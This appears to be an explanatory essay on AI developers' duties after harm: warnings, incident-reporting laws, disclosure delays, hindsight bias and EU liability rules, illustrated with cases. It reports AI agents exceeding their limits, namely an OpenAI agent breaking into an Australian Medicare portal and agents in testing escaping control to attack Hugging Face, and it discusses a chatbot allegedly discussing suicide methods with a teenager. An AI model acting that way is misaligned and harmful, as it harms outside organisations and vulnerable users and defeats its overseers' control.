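Manufacturers dislike the rule because it has no obvious end. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the two law professors who drafted the Restatement, as calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". A ladder maker, for example, might have to trace owners decades after the sale.

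A chatbot's developer has much less reason to object to a duty to warn. Suppose that, since an update six weeks ago, its model has been encouraging some users to stop taking psychiatric medicine. The developer knows about the risk from complaints and logs, or would if it had checked them as it should. It can email account holders and show a notice to anyone who opens the app. It can assume that users who followed the advice did not know it was dangerous. A notice costs almost nothing to send, and the harm could be fatal. If the court treats the chatbot as a product and the state accepts section 10, the developer would almost certainly have a duty to warn.

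The hardest condition to meet is that users can act on the warning. Most could phone a doctor, but a user in a manic episode may not believe the warning and might ask the chatbot whether to trust it. The developer therefore has to correct the model's answers on the subject before sending the warning.

The developer can't warn everyone directly. Some people use the model through another company's app, so the developer must rely on that company to pass the warning on. A user's family may be in the best position to help, but the developer doesn't know who they are and would need a very good reason to tell them about private conversations.

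Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes that leaving out a warning can easily look negligent because warnings cost so little, but that too many warnings can desensitise or confuse users. If the bad advice reached one in 10,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users, the developer would have 50,000 people to warn. A notice sent to every user would be irrelevant to the rest, and most of them would stop reading after a dozen such notices. The developer should use software to search the logs for the affected conversations, write directly to those users, and publish a general notice for anyone the search missed.

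### When a warning only shifts the burden

A warning can be enough if people can recognise the danger and have a safer alternative. A scientist who knows that a research tool invents references can look each one up. The same warning is much less useful to a schoolchild who has never searched a library catalogue.

The company can warn the nurses who use the triage tool, but patients bear the risk. If nurses have time to recheck only a third of the chest-pain rankings, a warning might help them catch about three of the ten heart attacks the tool misses each month. Doctors would catch nearly all ten if the software sent them every patient with chest pain. The company can check whether its warning works by counting how often nurses overrule the tool on chest pain. If that number doesn't rise, the warning has failed, even if every nurse has confirmed reading it.

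A warning also shifts blame onto the user. A nurse who follows a bad ranking after being warned looks careless, even though she still has forty patients and the same mistake would have been understandable before the warning. A company can check its motives by asking whether it would think a warning sufficient if it had to pay for every later injury. If it would instead repair or restrict the tool, it should do that now.

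Sometimes a developer can only warn people about a fault, as when others are running their own copies of an open-weight model. A developer that can change its system overnight has much less excuse for only giving a warning. It still has a duty to tell people about the fault after fixing it, since someone may be acting on bad advice the system gave earlier.

### What the law makes developers report

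The AI Act and two American state laws require reports to authorities. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a similar law.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
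| Start | In practice December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main triggers | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights |
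| Time limit | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

New York's limit has a narrow trigger, although it looks the strictest. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in certain ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California's definition is very similar.

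The woman with chest pain would probably not appear in a report under either state law, because a wrong ranking is not a loss of control and only one person was hurt. Under Article 73, once it applies, the triage company would have to report her injury within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if it established a likely link to the tool before then. If the tool counted as a medical device, the company would report mainly under device law instead. The European rule allows more time than New York's but would cover far more of the harm that AI systems ordinarily do.

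Article 73 also allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Before it informs the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason for the triage company to save a copy of the faulty version before rolling it back.

Until Article 73 starts to apply, a separate article of the Act is a partial substitute. It already requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

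None of these reporting duties requires anyone to tell the injured person. Both state laws also exempt the reports from public-records requests. That is defensible, because a report may describe an unrepaired weakness, but other developers must then rely on officials to pass on what they learn. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised yearly summaries, but these come too late to stop a fault from spreading. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then connect incidents that look isolated in any one state, though developers would still need a version they could read.

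### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

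More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met city officials the next morning, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response. Cruise's staff planned to show officials the video without commentary. In several meetings that day, a poor internet connection interrupted the video or made it hard to see, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

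Cruise gave reporters a similarly incomplete account. Before its leaders knew about the dragging, the company issued a statement about the human driver's role and its own car's braking, and it kept using that statement after they found out.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not see the full video until 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November.

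In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told officials, not for how its car drove. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, though cost and competition also influenced that decision.

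Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise had paid for the investigation, which is a reason for some caution. Even if no employee meant to deceive regulators, Cruise failed in its duty. A company that knows the most important fact about an accident has to put it into words and check that the listener has understood, but Cruise relied on playing a video over a bad connection.

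The omission also mattered for safety. The human driver largely caused the first impact, but the dragging resulted from a software decision that could recur in any Cruise car. Officials who didn't know about the dragging could not judge whether the fleet should stay on the road, and other robotaxi developers could not check whether their own cars would try to pull over with a person underneath.

### The Medicare portal

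OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website involved an unreleased model. The organisation it harmed had never been a user, so nobody there had reason to expect a message from OpenAI.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent running inside the company without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a health research institute and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

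OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

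The email was a poor way to tell a government that a foreign company's AI agent had broken into its systems, though it was reasonably good as a note to a technical team. It described how the model had got in and what it had read, stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed its officials on 22 September. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

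Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better "to inform even with partial information" and to reach several parts of government at once. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) adds that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have notified affected parties within days.

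The known harm was small. The data were mostly aggregate statistics, and the deputy prime minister called what the agent had accessed "not particularly sensitive". But OpenAI knew about the incident for 29 days before Services Australia did, and anyone else who found the same vulnerability in that time could have used it.

The breach would probably not have triggered any of the three laws in the table, since it injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and did not involve a high-risk system as the AI Act defines it. If one had applied, a 72-hour limit running from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day limit on 27 August. Australia is considering making reports of AI-related security incidents mandatory, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. The rule would help in a case like this only if it covered unauthorised access that hurts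 nobody and required the developer to tell the owner of the accessed system as well as a regulator.

### Good and bad reasons for delay

Kwon's reason for the delay, that the facts were uncertain, is the most common one. A company that reports too early may cause needless alarm or have to retract what it said. OpenAI also had a lot to sort through. It has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and its review covers about 50 petabytes of data. But the portal's owner needed only a few facts to start protecting it, and OpenAI had those by 12 August. If the report had been wrong, Services Australia would have lost a few days' work. Uncertainty is a reason to mark a first report as provisional and follow it up.

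A company that speaks early must correct what it said if new facts make it misleading. Cruise's first statement to the press may have been honest when it was written, but it became misleading once the leadership knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian and left the statement unchanged.

Security is a better reason for silence, but it justifies withholding information only from some people. Publishing the details of an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers, so OpenAI was right not to announce the vulnerability before Services Australia could fix it. But that did not justify delaying telling Services Australia. Likewise, a chatbot developer that discovers a way around its safeguards can tell other developers privately and publish the details once they have fixed their models. Security no longer justifies silence once the vulnerability is fixed or attackers already know about it.

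Legal exposure can delay disclosure, though companies rarely mention it in public. An early admission may help someone sue, and a company's lawyers may want to review every sentence before it goes out. But fear of a lawsuit is a bad reason to keep a victim waiting, because the company would be protecting itself at the expense of someone it has already harmed. While she waits, she may miss a treatment that would have helped or a deadline for bringing a claim, and logs that would support her case may be lost.

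Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Yet when Albanese made the breach public, he announced that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. Another company might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Authorities can reduce that temptation by treating a prompt, complete report as a reason for leniency, and a late or partial one as an offence in itself. A promise of immunity would go too far, because it would let a company escape the consequences of serious harm just by reporting it.

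Voluntary disclosure has tended to follow outside pressure. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI discussed one incident publicly only after a Reuters story about it. The company conceded that it had to disclose more and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. On 16 September 2026, six days after the email to Services Australia, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports are useful to other developers, since Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, but OpenAI chooses what goes into them.

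For each group it has not yet told, a company can ask what those people could do today with the information. The man who went home on Sunday could go back to hospital. Services Australia could have closed its portal, and San Francisco's officials could have asked Cruise to keep its cars off the road.

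## Judging blame and paying for harm

When the woman with chest pain learns that the software's assessment of her was wrong, she will want to know who was at fault and who will pay for her care. A court can order a company to compensate her without finding that anyone behaved badly. Judging fault takes more care because everyone already knows the outcome.

### Reconstructing a decision day by day

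A fair reviewer asks what people knew on each date, what they could have learned with reasonable effort, and what they could have done about it. For the triage tool, the answers might look like this:

| Day | What people knew | What they could have learned | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, before the update | The triage company knew that nurses abbreviate and that the model firm changes its model | Little about the new version, if the model firm gave no notice | The company could have set up a nightly check on old notes |
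| Sunday | Nobody knew of a fault | A nightly check would have exposed it | The company could have sent chest-pain cases to a doctor |
| Monday | The IT manager had two nurses' messages | A doctor could have re-ranked the day's notes in an afternoon | The manager could have phoned the company or paused the tool |
| Wednesday morning | The manager had the same two messages | Two more days of overrides might have shown a pattern | The same as on Monday, still in time for the woman |
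| Thursday | Everyone knew of the injury | The cause | Both could protect later patients |

The triage company failed on Friday or earlier, before there was any fault to find, and the manager failed on Monday. What people learned on Thursday matters for judging how they treated Friday's patients, but a reviewer who uses it to judge the earlier rows will blame them for not knowing something they only learned later.

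The third column should include only checks that a competent person would have thought worth the trouble at the time, since with enough effort someone could have learned almost anything. The reviewer should fill in the table from messages, logs and minutes before interviewing anyone, because people's memories change once they know what happened.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four endings was, given the account. People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a chance of about 34 per cent on average. He told others that the British had won, and they gave it about 57 per cent. In a further experiment he asked people who knew the ending to answer as if they did not, and they still overestimated its likelihood.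 Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent thought the risk justified it. Others read the same evidence, learned that a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. Of this group, 57 per cent said the city had been negligent. Warning another group about hindsight made almost no difference.

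Outcome bias is the separate error of rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the risk was known exactly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon performs a heart operation with an 8 per cent risk of death. Students rated the decision nearly a point higher on a seven-point scale when the patient lived than when he died. A death can be fair evidence that a doctor understated the risk, but Baron and Hershey had told the students that they knew everything the surgeon knew. Students they asked directly said the outcome should not count. Aiyer and colleagues found the same bias in a larger replication in 2023.

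Like the students who read short stories, American judges show hindsight bias, as Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). Warning reviewers about the bias does little good, so it is better not to tell them the outcome. The hospital could send the IT manager's file, up to Monday evening, to managers at ten other hospitals, mixed with similar files from weeks when nothing went wrong. If nine of the ten would have phoned the triage company, the manager can't attribute the criticism he receives to hindsight. If most would have filed the messages as he did, the hospital's reporting system is probably more at fault than he is.

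### Moral luck

Suppose two hospitals have the same faulty tool, and the IT manager at each ignores the same two messages. At one hospital, a passing doctor happens to notice the woman with chest pain and treats her at once, while at the other she waits three hours. Most people would blame the second manager more, although both managers acted the same way and only chance made the outcomes different.

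Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel's example is a driver with neglected brakes, who is to blame for a death if a child runs into the road but only for carelessness if none does. Yet people usually think that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control. Nagel saw that this principle is hard to limit once applied. The manager was also unlucky to be on duty that week, and perhaps to have grown up with a habit of putting things off. If we subtract everything outside his control, there may be nothing left to blame.

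Williams was more interested in how the person who caused the harm feels. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander does not, which Williams called agent-regret. We would think less of the driver if he didn't feel it.

Both observations make sense if blame for a decision is separate from what the person owes afterwards. The two managers made the same decision on the same evidence and deserve the same criticism, but only one owes a patient an apology, and only one hospital has an injury to pay for. Someone could reply that the second manager is worse because he helped to injure someone. The outcome-bias experiments are some evidence against this reply, because people reject the influence of outcomes when asked about it directly, but experiments can't settle a moral question.

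A hospital should treat a near miss as seriously as an injury when it disciplines or retrains staff. If it acts only when someone gets hurt, staff will learn that ignoring messages is usually safe.

### Whether a learning system leaves anyone to blame

Some philosophers think that nobody may be at fault for a harm, even if investigators can reconstruct events perfectly. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker of a learning machine doesn't write the rules it ends up following, and its operator can't predict them. Matthias concluded that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume the responsibility for them" (quoted in Porter, Habli and colleagues, *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing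 Autonomy of Systems*, 2018). He thought that society must either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that ordinary ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Porter and colleagues divide the missing control into two parts. Causal control is control over what a system does, and epistemic control is an understanding of how it does it. The triage company has much of the causal control because it decided that its tool would rank patients, but it has little epistemic control because nobody there can explain how the model gets from "CP" to "non-urgent".

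The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different obstacle, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The triage tool has both this problem and Matthias's, though Thompson's can arise without a machine and Matthias's can arise with a single programmer.

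Thompson's answer was to hold individuals responsible. An official who contributed to a bad result is responsible unless they have an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. Other people's involvement is not an excuse and does not reduce the official's blame. If the nurses' messages had gone to ten managers, and each had ignored them because the others had them too, all ten would be negligent. Assigning the duties in advance makes this less likely.

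Matthias's argument needs other answers, and the most important is that people can be negligent about a machine even if they can't control its individual outputs. Porter and colleagues accept that negligence can be blameworthy. The triage company was negligent if it skipped the nightly check on old notes.

People can also take responsibility without being at fault. Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), praised the readiness of people to accept the consequences of their actions, even ones they could not have prevented. Maximilian Kiener asked in 2022 whether this could fill the responsibility gap for AI. He concluded that people can sometimes make themselves answerable after the harm without becoming blameworthy. They then owe the victim an explanation and a response. The head of the triage company could do this for the injured woman. It would be worth something to her, but it depends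 on the company's goodwill.

Victims can be compensated before anyone settles who is to blame. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) distinguish the responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, from the liability gap, where victims bear losses that the makers, operators or users of a system should bear. Lawmakers can close the liability gap by making someone pay even if nobody was careless.

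### How control after release weakens Matthias's argument

Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning in use, which makes them harder for their makers to predict. With most hosted language models, the developer instead fixes the parameters after training and later replaces the model with another version. The developer can also record the model's answers and stop the model at any time. A water company can't control each bacterium in its pipes, but it can test the water every day and close the valve, so people don't generally think the bacteria create a responsibility gap.

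Control after release therefore narrows the gap as evidence arrives. Suppose the new version misjudged a patient on Saturday night, two hours after the update. If the developers had tested it with reasonable care, the resulting injury may be nobody's fault. But warnings had appeared by Monday, and by Wednesday the hospital had ignored them for two days, though it could have acted on them without understanding the model.

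Matthias's argument still applies where this control fails. A developer can't stop other people's copies of an open-weight model, though it can still be to blame for publishing the weights. Some harm happens faster than anyone could detect it, and some faults are too rare for reasonable monitoring to catch. Porter and colleagues add that copies of a system may learn different things in use, so that each behaves differently from the one the engineers tested. A chatbot that remembers its conversations with one user has a mild version of this problem.

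When a serious injury is nobody's fault, it would be unjust to leave the victim to pay for it or to blame someone because it's convenient. The injury isn't a scandal in itself, since accidents have always happened.

### The moral crumple zone

The easiest person to blame is often whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

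On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off in self-driving mode. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms, and had cut its test-car crews from two people to one. The car's only safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at a phone.

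The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Uber could have reviewed video of its drivers at work but rarely did.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else at the company faced charges. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

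The case fits Elish's idea only partly. Vasquez deserved blame, because she had a working brake pedal, her job was mainly to watch the road, and the board thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had removed the second crew member and seldom looked at its own videos. Managers made those choices months before the crash, with more time to think than Vasquez had. Her fault does not excuse theirs, and it was unjust that only she faced criminal charges.

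One way to spot a crumple zone is to ask how an ordinary competent person would have done in the same job. If most would have caught the error, the individual failed, but if many would have missed it, whoever designed the job failed. The nurse with forty patients is a much purer example of a crumple zone than Vasquez.

### The European Union's liability rules from December 2026

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. It does not apply to free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm,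 or the loss of private property or data, but not for an AI system's unfair refusal of a loan.

The directive's most important idea for AI is "manufacturer's control", defined in Article 4(5). A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to changes in the product, including updates and new components that others supply. It also has control if it is merely able to supply updates. The developer of a hosted system therefore keeps control as long as it hosts the system.

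Control affects the date at which a court judges the product. Under the 1985 directive, which still covers older products, that date is when the maker put the product into circulation, roughly the time of sale. The maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. If the triage company sold a sound tool in January and an update made it defective in March, the company could argue under this directive that it owes nothing.

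If a maker keeps control of a product after release, Article 7(2)(e) of the new directive moves the relevant date to the moment the product leaves the maker's control. Article 11 keeps the later-defect defence but removes it when the defect comes from something within the maker's control, including software, a faulty update, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update that the product needed to remain safe. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates.

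This fits the moral argument that duties should follow control, but it also gives companies a reason to give up control. If a developer ships software it can't update, the product will be judged as it was at release. Other EU rules will limit this tactic by requiring security updates for many digital products, but regulators should scrutinize any company that starts claiming remote updates are too difficult.

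### One claim from start to finish

Suppose the triage company first supplies its tool in January 2027. The weekend update comes in March, and the woman's losses amount to €300,000.

She sues the triage company, which made the finished product. She has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She can't see inside the tool, but once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its logs. If the company fails to disclose them, the court will presume the tool was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, for example with evidence that her heart was already damaged when she arrived.

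The company argues that the tool had no fault when it went on the market and that the fault arose later, in March. This defence fails because the company could update the tool itself and had built it on a model that it allowed another firm to change. The company also argues that nobody could have discovered the fault. Article 11 allows this defence only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made discovery impossible while the product was in the maker's control, and a nightly check on old notes would have revealed the fault.

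The model firm may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. It can avoid liability if the fault lay in the triage tool's design or in the triage company's instructions, for instance if the company had told the model firm to expect full sentences. If both firms are liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the woman can collect the full €300,000 from either. If she collects from the triage company and a court later assigns 40 per cent of the liability to the model firm, the triage company can recover €120,000 from the model firm. If the model firm has gone bankrupt, the triage company bears that loss and the woman keeps her money. A small software supplier can agree in its contract that the company using its component will not seek repayment, but this does not affect the victim's claim.

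The hospital is not a maker unless it has substantially modified the tool, so any claim against it would rest on national negligence law. The triage company can't reduce what it owes her by pointing to the IT manager, because under Article 13 a third party's act or omission does not reduce the maker's liability. Her own fault could reduce it, for example if she had walked out against a nurse's advice. She can therefore be paid in full while the companies and the hospital are still arguing over who is to blame.

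### When a recall becomes evidence

A company that recalls a product may help its opponents in court. Under Article 7(2)(g) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must take into account any recall or other safety intervention by an authority or a company. By contrast, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The official notes on the rule quote an English judge's refusal to hold that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before", but they give the rule's main purpose as encouraging people to make things safer.

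In a hypothetical case, twenty people have already sued a developer for €300,000 each, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If a recall raised that chance to 70 per cent, it would add €1.2 million (20 × 0.2 × €300,000) to the damages the developer expects to pay. Each future injury the recall prevented would save the developer €150,000 (0.5 × €300,000). If the developer expects a recall to prevent fewer than eight injuries, it saves money by not issuing one, even though this leaves people in danger.

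That calculation leaves out fines and the risk that the company's silence will be discovered, and a company that discloses its logs can't easily hide what it knew. The directive also gives companies some protection. Under Article 7(3), a court can't find a product defective solely because a better version or an update came later. But this gives a company a reason to describe a repair as an improvement, a problem American vehicle regulators also faced with Tesla's silent update.

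The European rule is easier to defend in a system that doesn't require proof of fault. A recall is often good evidence that the product was defective, but weak evidence that anyone was at fault for not noticing the defect sooner. An injured person who needs to prove only the defect should be able to use the recall as evidence. Regulators can offset the disincentive to recall by counting a prompt recall in the company's favour when they set fines.

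The American bar also has exceptions. Before the trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla asked the court to exclude evidence of its December 2023 recall of more than 2 million cars. According to Fortune (2025), the recall concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which did too little to alert inattentive drivers. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled in the *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine* that the plaintiffs could use the recall to show that better precautions had been feasible. They could not use other later changes to Autopilot to prove Tesla's culpability, but they could seek punitive damages by showing that Tesla had known of a defect from similar crashes and failed to respond. An American company can therefore face punitive damages for failing to fix a known defect, which partly restores the incentive to act.

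### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the system had detected the Tahoe but failed to warn McGee. Tesla blamed McGee alone. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) pointed out that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and argued that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

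In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Under Florida law, Tesla was not liable for his share, and he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

| | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's side | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

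More than four fifths of what Tesla has to pay is therefore punishment. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still before the federal appeals court that July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

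In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups made a version of the hindsight objection. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and the brief argues that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019. It warns that makers who fear such verdicts will leave out new safety technology. Punishing a company for lacking features that nobody yet had would be unfair, but a feature can be feasible before it is standard. Restricting where Autopilot works is largely a matter of software, and Tesla did not dispute that the more frequent alerts in its 2023 update were feasible.

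The European rule would have changed the date of judgement very little, because the car was new when it crashed. It would matter much more for a five-year-old Tesla whose software the company had kept updating. The rule on sharing liability would have made a larger difference, because Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation despite McGee's fault and would then have had to pursue him for his share. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less for grief and pain.

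The jury was right not to put all the blame on McGee, even though he deserved most of it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". A company that advertises the driver as a formality can't fairly treat him as the only safeguard when the car crashes. Whether Tesla's conduct deserved $200 million in punishment is much harder to say, and knowing that someone had died may have influenced the jurors.

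The case also depended partly on data from the crash. Without such data, nobody can reconstruct what a system detected or when. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have some of the data, but an outside researcher retrieved them. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for violations she called "willful".

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco, claiming negligence and a defective product. They allege that GPT-4o discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened. In October they amended the complaint to accuse the company of deliberately weakening its safeguards before he died.

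OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It attributed the harm partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, because its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safety measures. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. At that point, the court had not decided what caused his death or whether ChatGPT counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida had allowed product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, to proceed.

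If the allegation about the flags is true, OpenAI will find it hard to plead ignorance. If nobody read the flags, the company didn't know what they showed, but it could have found out. A service with hundreds of millions of users can't have a person read every flagged message, and many flags are false alarms, but software could have picked out an account with hundreds of flags for a person to review. The defence of misuse is also weak on its own, because it is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager will use a popular chatbot, whatever the terms of service forbid.

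### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI for a July attack in which hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. The models were still in testing, so the case concerns harm to outsiders before release, but it raises the same questions about what a developer knew and when.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment with their usual protections removed. The state claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also accuses the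 company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026) that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Other laboratories' troubles don't excuse OpenAI, for the same reason that rival cars' fuel tanks didn't excuse Ford. Those troubles may even count against OpenAI if they made the danger better known.

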